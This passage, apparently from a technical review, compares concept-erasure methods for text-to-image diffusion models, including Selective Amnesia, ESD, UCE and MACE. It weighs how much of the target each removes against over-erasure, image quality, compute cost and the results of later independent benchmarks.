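Removing more of a target concept usually does more harm to the model's other outputs. Researchers call this harm over-erasure when it affects similar concepts that were meant to stay.

Varying ESD's strength setting, η, shows the trade-off between erasure and quality. Gandikota and colleagues erased nudity at three strengths and had each model draw the ten objects in Imagenette, a set of easily recognised classes such as churches and golf balls. They then used an image classifier to identify the objects.

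| η | Nudity removed | Loss of object accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83% | 7% |
| 3 | 88% | 14% |
| 10 | 92% | 34% |

The step from 3 to 10 removed only four more percentage points of nudity and cost another 20 of accuracy.

Erasing objects did more harm, probably because objects have more in common with one another than with nudity. Gandikota and colleagues trained ten models with η at 1, each to forget one Imagenette class. On average, the classifier's accuracy on the erased class fell from 78.2% to 12.6%, but accuracy on the other nine also fell, from 78.2% to 63.2%. The French horn disappeared almost completely (99.6% to 0.4%), and accuracy on the other classes fell most in that model, from 75.8% to 49.4%. At the other extreme, the classifier still recognised 54.2% of churches, because the model had mainly stopped drawing crosses, and accuracy on the other classes fell by only seven points.

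Erasing artistic styles did less unintended damage. Gandikota and colleagues showed 13 participants five real works by an artist and a sixth picture, and asked them to rate from 1 to 5 how likely it was that the same artist had made the sixth. Stable Diffusion's imitations scored 3.21, about the same as real works by a similar artist (3.16). Erasing the artist lowered the score to 1.12 with ESD-x and 2.00 with Safe Latent Diffusion. When a different artist was erased, the imitations scored 2.92 with ESD-x and 2.50 with Safe Latent Diffusion, so both methods also weakened styles they weren't meant to erase.

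Safe Latent Diffusion has its own strength settings. Schramowski and colleagues generated ten images for every I2P prompt and counted an image as inappropriate if NudeNet found exposed genitalia or a second classifier, Q16, flagged it. They measured FID on COCO, a standard collection of captioned photographs.

| Setting | Inappropriate images | FID |
|---|---|---|
| Off | 39% | 14.43 |
| Weak | 29% | 15.81 |
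| Medium | 19% | 16.90 |
| Strong | 13% | 18.28 |
| Strongest | 9% | 18.76 |

Q16 has a false alarm rate of roughly 9%, so most of the images it still flags at the strongest setting may be harmless. But the loss of quality may be larger than the table shows. When Gandikota and colleagues ran the method, they got an FID of 18.71 for the medium setting and 25.29 for the strongest.

Schramowski and colleagues argue that FID does not always match what people prefer. In their user study, participants judged the safer image at least as good as the original about 63% of the time, which the researchers interpret as a slight preference for the safer images. But that figure counts ties in the method's favour. If a quarter of the verdicts were ties and the rest split evenly, it would be 62.5%. The study is better evidence that participants saw little difference than that they preferred the safer images.

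On the same kind of test, Concept Ablation raised FID only from 16.35 to 16.99 on average. ESD-u lowered it from 14.50 to 13.68 with η at 1 and raised it to 17.27 with η at 3. Gandikota and colleagues suggest that the score improved because the photographs contain no nudity, so images from a model that avoids nudity resemble them more. The original models' scores differ between the papers, so only the changes are worth comparing.

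FID on everyday photographs is also a poor measure of over-erasure, because few captions mention concepts closely related to the target. Kumari and colleagues therefore tested related concepts separately, such as other cat breeds after erasing Grumpy Cat, using CLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a text. Concept Ablation mostly preserved these concepts, though Monet's style sometimes deteriorated when they erased Van Gogh's. The erasure was also incomplete, since the prompt "starry night painting" still produced Van Gogh's picture until they erased that phrase too.

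They also removed the combination "kids with guns" while keeping "kids" and "guns" as separate concepts. Given that prompt, the retrained model drew children without guns. Its pictures matched "kids" about as well as the original model's by CLIP score (0.62 against 0.63) but matched "guns" less well (0.52 against 0.60). In the samples they show, pictures of children alone and of guns alone stayed similar to the original model's. For eight memorised images, the average share of generated images that were near-copies fell from 60.1% to 0.3%.

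Heng and Soh reported no FID for Stable Diffusion, although they had measured it on their small models. Their evidence on neighbouring concepts consists of sample pictures. After they erased Angelina Jolie from the model, its pictures of Jennifer Aniston changed slightly, while those of Oprah Winfrey and Jackie Chan hardly changed. They attributed this to Aniston's greater resemblance to Jolie. Retraining only the cross-attention layers prevented the change but made the erasure less likely to extend to prompts like the one about *Maleficent*. They recommended retraining all layers for broad erasure and only cross-attention where preserving neighbouring concepts matters more, and left measuring the trade-off precisely to later work.

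Forget-Me-Not's results are the hardest to compare. After erasing Elon Musk and Taylor Swift together, Zhang and colleagues noticed small changes in pose and style in pictures of Bill Gates and of men in general. For their main measure, the Memorization Score, the model learns an artificial word from pictures of the target. The score is the similarity between the text encoder's representations of that word and of the target's real name. Forgetting should lower the score, which fell from 0.943 to 0.848 for Musk and from 0.916 to 0.684 for Van Gogh. But "apple" scored only 0.696 before any forgetting, so a low score does not by itself mean that a concept has been erased. Later researchers ran common tests on the methods, and *Holistic Unlearning Benchmark* (2024) found that none excelled on every criterion.

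### Running costs

Selective Amnesia took by far the longest to train. Heng and Soh needed about 20 hours on four RTX A6000 graphics cards, or 80 GPU-hours, to make a model forget one celebrity. In preliminary experiments, they had reached similar results in six hours on two cards, or 12 GPU-hours. For nudity, they trained for 500 passes over the replacement images instead of 200, which suggests a run about two and a half times as long. Training Stable Diffusion 2.0 took 150,000 GPU-hours, about 1,900 times as many as the 80 for a celebrity, though on different hardware.

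The original model also had to generate 1,000 replacement images and 5,000 images for replay. The replay images do not depend on the target concept, so they could be reused to erase other concepts.

The small replay set is one reason Heng and Soh could use Fisher information at a scale Kumari and colleagues had thought infeasible. The other is that they used only the diagonal of the Fisher matrix, which has one entry per weight. The full matrix has an entry for every pair of weights, or 10¹⁸ entries for a model with a billion weights. Using only the diagonal ignores how weights act together.

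The estimate can still require a lot of computation. With 1,000 noise levels per image, a full estimate would take five million gradient calculations, while 200 passes over 1,000 replacement images take 200,000. The reported 20 hours are for training, and the paper gives no separate time for the estimate.

Kumari and colleagues reported that Concept Ablation takes about five minutes per concept. They used two A6000s, on which 100 training steps took three minutes, and most runs lasted 100 or 200 steps. By that count, Selective Amnesia needed between 70 and 480 times as many GPU-hours. But the five minutes can hardly include generating the 1,000 training images, which took 200 denoising steps each. The large difference is in training, since Concept Ablation's 200,000 steps of image generation are not far below the 300,000 for Selective Amnesia, which generated 6,000 images at 50 steps each.

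Forget-Me-Not can be faster still. Zhang and colleagues report that some concepts take as few as 35 training steps, or about 30 seconds. Learning an artificial word beforehand takes extra time, as does finding the right settings for a difficult concept. Gandikota and colleagues report ESD's training in updates instead of hours. ESD needs 1,000 updates, each on a single image, and the model must generate a partly denoised picture before each one.

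Safe Latent Diffusion needs no training, but it makes three noise predictions at each step instead of the two that ordinary guidance makes. At 50 steps per image, this adds 50 predictions to every image generated. Generating the 6,000 images for Selective Amnesia takes 600,000 predictions, and Safe Latent Diffusion adds the same number after 12,000 images. Safe Latent Diffusion would therefore take much less computation for someone who makes a few hundred pictures, while a service that makes millions would need less if it retrained once with Selective Amnesia.

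## How has Selective Amnesia fared against later methods and in independent tests?

Selective Amnesia did worse in other researchers' tests than in Heng and Soh's own. It still removed most of its targets, but it harmed the rest of the model more than competing methods did. Heng and Soh had not measured that harm on Stable Diffusion.

The broadest of these tests is the *Holistic Unlearning Benchmark*, which Moon, Lee and colleagues posted in 2024 and revised in 2025. They ran seven methods on Stable Diffusion 1.5: Selective Amnesia, Safe Latent Diffusion, Concept Ablation, ESD, and the newer UCE, MACE and Receler. UCE and MACE calculate new cross-attention weights with a formula. Receler keeps the original weights and trains a small add-on network with ESD's loss.

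### Seven methods on the same targets

The benchmark has 33 target concepts: ten celebrities, ten artists' styles, ten characters such as Pikachu, and three kinds of unsafe content (nudity, violence and disturbing images). Each target comes with 16,000 prompts. A language model wrote about 10,000 of them, most far more detailed than "a photo of Pikachu". Another 5,000 are translations of 1,000 of these prompts into five languages, and the last 1,000 are deliberate attempts to bring the target back. Moon and colleagues judged the methods on six criteria:

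- faithfulness: how often the target still appears, and how good the images are;
- alignment: how well images match their prompts, including the rest of a prompt that names the target;
- pinpoint-ness: how many related concepts the model can still draw;
- multilingual robustness: whether the erasure holds in other languages;
- attack robustness: whether it holds against deliberate attempts to undo it;
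- efficiency: time, memory and storage.

To measure pinpoint-ness, they took the 100 dictionary words closest to each target, as measured by CLIP, and generated ten images per word. Except for memory and storage, the figures in the table are averages over the four target categories.

| Method | Images showing the target | FID | Related concepts still drawn | Time on one A6000 | Memory (GiB) | Storage (GB) |
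|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 64.9% | 13.2 | 59.2% | – | – | – |
| Safe Latent Diffusion | 22.8% | 16.6 | 50.2% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Concept Ablation | 30.1% | 14.2 | 52.8% | 37 min | 10.8 | 0.12 |
| ESD | 14.3% | 14.5 | 26.0% | 106 min | 17.4 | 3.28 |
| UCE | 25.0% | 13.8 | 53.5% | 6 s | 6.6 | 3.28 |
| Selective Amnesia | 17.3% | 32.6 | 13.1% | 500 h | 39.6 | 6.15 |
| Receler | 8.6% | 15.2 | 31.6% | 100 min | 16.4 | 0.01 |
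| MACE | 14.8% | 15.3 | 30.6% | 140 min | 11.5 | 4.07 |

Selective Amnesia came fourth at removing the target. It did best with celebrities, who appeared in only 0.2% of its images, compared with 8.5% for ESD, although ESD scored better in Heng and Soh's own test. The order may have reversed because a badly drawn face also counts as a successful erasure, and the benchmark's other scores suggest that Selective Amnesia's images were often poor.

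Selective Amnesia's FID of 32.6 is about twice that of any rival. Part of this comes from the model edited to erase all three kinds of unsafe content at once, which scored 53.4, but the celebrity models also averaged 23.7. When FID is measured against the original model's images instead of real photographs, Selective Amnesia scores 21.6 and the other methods score between 3.2 and 4.9.

Related concepts also suffered. After Selective Amnesia erased Van Gogh, none of the ten images for "Manet" matched the prompt, compared with all ten from the original model and nine after Concept Ablation. Erasing Pikachu reduced the number of correct images of bananas, which share its colour, from eight in ten to two. But the model with Mickey Mouse erased also failed on all ten images for the unrelated prompt "king", so much of the damage is probably a general decline rather than confusion between related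 concepts.

Replay and the EWC penalty are supposed to prevent this. Moon and colleagues used Heng and Soh's settings except for the replacement concepts, and they don't investigate the cause. When image quality fell on STL10, a dataset with ten classes, Heng and Soh blamed repeated training on only 5,000 replay images. The same number of images covers a much smaller share of what Stable Diffusion can draw, so the explanation may apply even more strongly here.

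The benchmark also casts doubt on Selective Amnesia's apparent main advantage, that its images still fit the rest of the prompt. Moon and colleagues used a language model to list the other objects in each prompt and a vision model to check for them in the images. The vision model detected 50.8% of these objects in Selective Amnesia's images, 54.8% in ESD's and 60.1% in Concept Ablation's.

Selective Amnesia also took longer to run than Heng and Soh had reported. Erasing one celebrity took 476 hours on a single GPU, almost 20 days, compared with their 80 GPU-hours. Moon and colleagues' figure includes data preparation, and they attribute the length to the Fisher information and the 200 training passes. If the 80 hours cover training alone, the Fisher estimate probably accounts for most of the difference. It depends only on the original model and the replay images, so someone erasing several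 concepts could calculate it once and reuse it. Concept Ablation also took longer than the five minutes its developers reported. It took 15 minutes for a style and an hour for a celebrity, for whom the benchmark used more training steps.

No method did well on everything. Receler removed targets best, in English, in translation and under attack, but was the worst at drawing the rest of the prompt. UCE had the best average rank (2.8 out of 7) and preserved related concepts best, but it hardly affected nudity, which appeared in 51.5% of images before erasure and 51.4% after. Selective Amnesia had the worst average rank, 5.7. The trade-off between criteria does not explain its rank, because ESD, from March 2023, beat it on all nine of the benchmark's overall scores.

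Some of the smaller differences, such as 14.3% against 17.3%, are uncertain. No ready-made classifier existed for the characters and styles, so Moon and colleagues used a vision-language model, which was correct about 83% of the time when they tested it. The difference in FID does not depend on that model.

### What the later methods changed

EWC discourages changes to weights that matter to the model's existing knowledge. Fan, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *SalUn*, instead looked for the weights that matter most to the target. They calculate the gradient of the training loss L_f on images of the target and build a mask from it:

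m_i = 1 if |∂L_f/∂θ_i| ≥ γ, and 0 otherwise

The threshold γ is usually the median, so half the weights can change and the rest stay frozen. Training then moves the noise prediction for the target's name towards the prediction for another concept, while ordinary training on retained images protects the other concepts. SalUn can freely change a weight that matters both to the target and to everything else, whereas EWC penalises changes to it. When the weights were chosen at random instead, some pictures turned to noise and the remaining classes deteriorated.

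Fan and colleagues compared SalUn mainly with ESD and Forget-Me-Not. They erased each of the ten Imagenette classes in turn and measured how often images generated from the class's name no longer showed that class. The averages were 99.8% for SalUn, 99.4% for ESD and 42.5% for Forget-Me-Not.

Wu, Le and colleagues (2024), in *Erasing Undesirable Influence in Diffusion Models*, tackled a different problem. Selective Amnesia adds up its losses for erasure and preservation, so it follows the sum of their gradients. Where the gradients point in opposite directions, progress on one loss can undo progress on the other. Their method, EraseDiff, treats erasure as a constraint. In each round, a copy of the model takes a few steps towards forgetting alone. The difference g between the model's forgetting loss and the copy's shows how much erasure is left to do. The model then takes a small step against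 the direction

δ = ∇L_r + λ∇g, with λ = max(0, (a − ∇g · ∇L_r) / ‖∇g‖²)

Here L_r is the loss on the images to remember, and the small positive number a sets how fast g must shrink. Suppose the model has two weights, ∇L_r is (1, 0), ∇g is (−1, 1) and a is 0.2. Adding the two gradients with a fixed weight of 0.1 on erasure gives (0.9, 0.1), and a step in the opposite direction increases g. EraseDiff instead sets λ to 0.6, which gives (0.4, 0.6), and a step in the opposite direction lowers both L_r and g.

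Wu and colleagues first tested Selective Amnesia on a small diffusion model that had to forget CIFAR10's airplanes. It erased more than their own method, EraseDiff. A classifier gave "airplane" an average probability of 0.06 with Selective Amnesia, 0.07 with SalUn, and 0.22 and 0.24 with two versions of EraseDiff. Selective Amnesia's FID of 8.19 lay between those of the two EraseDiff versions, 7.61 and 8.66. EraseDiff's main advantage was speed. It took 12.7 minutes, while SalUn took 28 and Selective Amnesia took 140. These times exclude the Fisher estimate that Selective Amnesia also needs, so its full difference from the other methods is larger.

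The order changed on Stable Diffusion. When the target was nudity, Wu and colleagues measured an FID of 25.6 for Selective Amnesia, 25.1 for SalUn, 17.0 for EraseDiff and 15.8 for ESD. EraseDiff also left less nudity than ESD or Selective Amnesia, and SalUn was also strong at erasure. Selective Amnesia had the highest CLIP score of the four, so its images still matched everyday captions. That conflicts with the *Holistic Unlearning Benchmark*, where it ranked second to last on a similar test with a different scoring model. But both studies found that Selective Amnesia greatly reduced image quality. Their FID scales seem comparable, since ESD's score for unsafe content was almost the same in both (15.7 in the benchmark).

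UCE, short for Unified Concept Editing, needs no training images at all. Gandikota, who led the work on ESD, published it with colleagues in 2023. It changes the cross-attention matrices that turn each word's vector into keys and values. The new matrix W should treat the target's vector c_i as the old one treated a replacement's vector c_i*, and should leave the vectors c_j of protected words as they were:

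minimise Σ ‖W c_i − W_old c_i*‖² + Σ ‖W c_j − W_old c_j‖²

This is a least-squares problem, which a single matrix calculation solves exactly. How well the result works depends on how much the target's vector overlaps with a protected word's. If the two are at right angles, W can satisfy both terms. If they were identical, with an old output of 4 and a replacement output of 2, the best W would give 3 for both words, leaving the target half erased and the protected word half changed.

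The text encoder mixes information between words, so other words in a prompt carry traces of the target. *MACE* therefore uses a similar formula on those words. To erase "airplane", it gives them the keys and values they would have in a prompt about the sky. MACE then trains a small set of extra weights for each target to shrink its attention map, much as Forget-Me-Not does, but only in the part of the picture that shows the target. A last formula merges these sets. Lu, Wang and colleagues erased 100 celebrities from one model this way, whereas Heng and Soh had erased celebrities one at a time. A face detector then recognised the erased celebrities in 4.3% of their images, and 100 others who were meant to stay in 84.6% of theirs.

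In their test of nudity erasure on the I2P prompts, Lu, Wang and colleagues counted 111 exposed body parts with MACE and 182 with UCE, compared with 743 for the original model. They copied their figure for Selective Amnesia, 292, from Heng and Soh's paper, where the count for the original model was 809. Measured against the baseline from the same test, MACE reduced the count by 85%, UCE by 76% and Selective Amnesia by 64%.

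The *Holistic Unlearning Benchmark* tested all three methods and ranked them differently. On its own nudity prompts, 29.8% of Selective Amnesia's images still counted as nudity, against 39.9% for MACE and 51.4% for UCE. The benchmark used a different detector, Q16, and each model also had to erase violence and disturbing content. Which method removes more nudity therefore depends heavily on the test. On I2P prompts, the benchmark found unsafe content in 25.7% of Selective Amnesia's images, 18.9% of ESD's and 16.0% of Safe Latent Diffusion's. Heng and Soh also found that ESD and Safe Latent Diffusion beat their method, Selective Amnesia, on I2P.

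### Side effects and depth of erasure

Several studies from 2025 and 2026 did not test Selective Amnesia, so what they imply about it can only be inferred. *Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (Saha, Saha and colleagues, 2025) tested UCE, MACE, ESD and three other methods with 5,056 prompts about everyday objects. The original model correctly drew the concepts meant to be kept 92% of the time. After erasure this fell to 67% with UCE and to between 53% and 58% with the others, and concepts close to the target were affected most. Attributes also ended up on the wrong object. For example, a model with "couch" erased gave the couch's blue colour to a potted plant. Selective Amnesia would probably have done no better, since it preserved fewer related concepts than UCE, MACE or ESD when Moon and colleagues tested all four.

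Some of this damage may be unavoidable. Wang, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues (2026), in *You Can't Have It Both Ways*, recorded the activity that prompts produce in one of Stable Diffusion's cross-attention layers. Each concept occupies a region in the space of possible activity, and they define its entanglement κ as the share of that region that overlaps with other concepts' regions. Their estimates range from 0.27 for "castle" to 0.89 for "dog". They then proved a lower bound on the damage:

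γ ≥ κ(1 − ε)/L

Here ε is the highest probability, over all prompts, that the target still appears, γ is the average shift in activity for other concepts' prompts, and L measures how strongly such shifts affect the pictures. With L at 1 and ε at 0.05, γ must be at least 0.85 when erasing "dog" and at least 0.26 when erasing "castle". The proof assumes that small changes in activity have limited effects on the picture and that erasure must move the target's activity by some minimum amount.

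Wang and colleagues tested 13 methods and found none that both erased a concept thoroughly and preserved related concepts well. STEREO, one of the most thorough at erasing, scored 32 out of 100 for preserving related concepts when it erased "castle" and 2 when it erased "dog".

The theorem is not specific to any method, so it should also apply to Selective Amnesia where the assumptions hold. But it sets only a minimum, and it cannot explain why Selective Amnesia did worse than ESD, MACE and Receler on the same targets in the *Holistic Unlearning Benchmark*. All three left less of the target on average and preserved roughly two to two and a half times as many related concepts.

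Erasure may remove a model's knowledge of the target or only steer the model elsewhere. Later tests recovered supposedly erased concepts from models treated with several methods, including ESD, whose developers had presented its erasure as permanent. *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* (Lu, Kriplani and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes between avoidance, where the prompt no longer leads to the concept, and destruction, where the model becomes unlikely to produce it at all. UCE and ESD behaved more like avoidance. Methods closer to destruction resisted recovery better but did more harm to unrelated concepts, which an image classifier recognised in 75% of images after UCE and in only 53% after STEREO.

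Lu, Kriplani and colleagues did not test Selective Amnesia, and it is hard to classify as avoidance or destruction. Its loss trains the model to give a new response to the target's name and never acts directly against pictures of the target, which suggests avoidance. The wide damage looks more like destruction. In the *Holistic Unlearning Benchmark*, deliberate attempts brought the target back in 16.6% of its images, close to ESD's 14.8% and well below UCE's 25.2%. Lu, Kriplani and colleagues found that methods closer to destruction tend to produce the same substitute each time, but that sign would not help classify Selective Amnesia, because the user chooses its substitute.

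### Newer models and benchmarks

Heng and Soh, Wu and colleagues, and Moon and colleagues all ran Selective Amnesia on Stable Diffusion 1.4 or 1.5, both from 2022. Many newer generators use a transformer and learn by flow matching, in which the network predicts a direction from noise towards an image instead of the noise itself. Wang and colleagues found that erasure also damaged neighbouring concepts in one of these, FLUX. FLUX's text encoder showed no measurable overlap between the concepts they tested, so a better text encoder may not be enough to prevent the damage.

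Selective Amnesia's results on the older models do not show how it would perform on FLUX. The replacement and replay losses should carry over if the flow-matching error takes the place of the noise error, but the theorem would need a new proof because it relies on a bound on the likelihood. Memory could also be a problem, because EWC stores an old value and an importance score for every weight. Its memory use therefore grows with model size, and it already took nearly 40 GiB for Stable Diffusion 1.5.

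Recent comparisons provide little evidence about Selective Amnesia. In September 2026, *eval-unlearn* (Mansi, Raghavan and colleagues, 2026) introduced a library and public leaderboard with 12 methods, all set up for Stable Diffusion 1.4 or a variant of it. The methods include Safe Latent Diffusion, ESD, Concept Ablation, UCE and MACE, but not Selective Amnesia. *Concept Acupuncturist* (2026), a method paper from October, uses the newer SDXL-Turbo, with ESD, UCE and two later methods as baselines.
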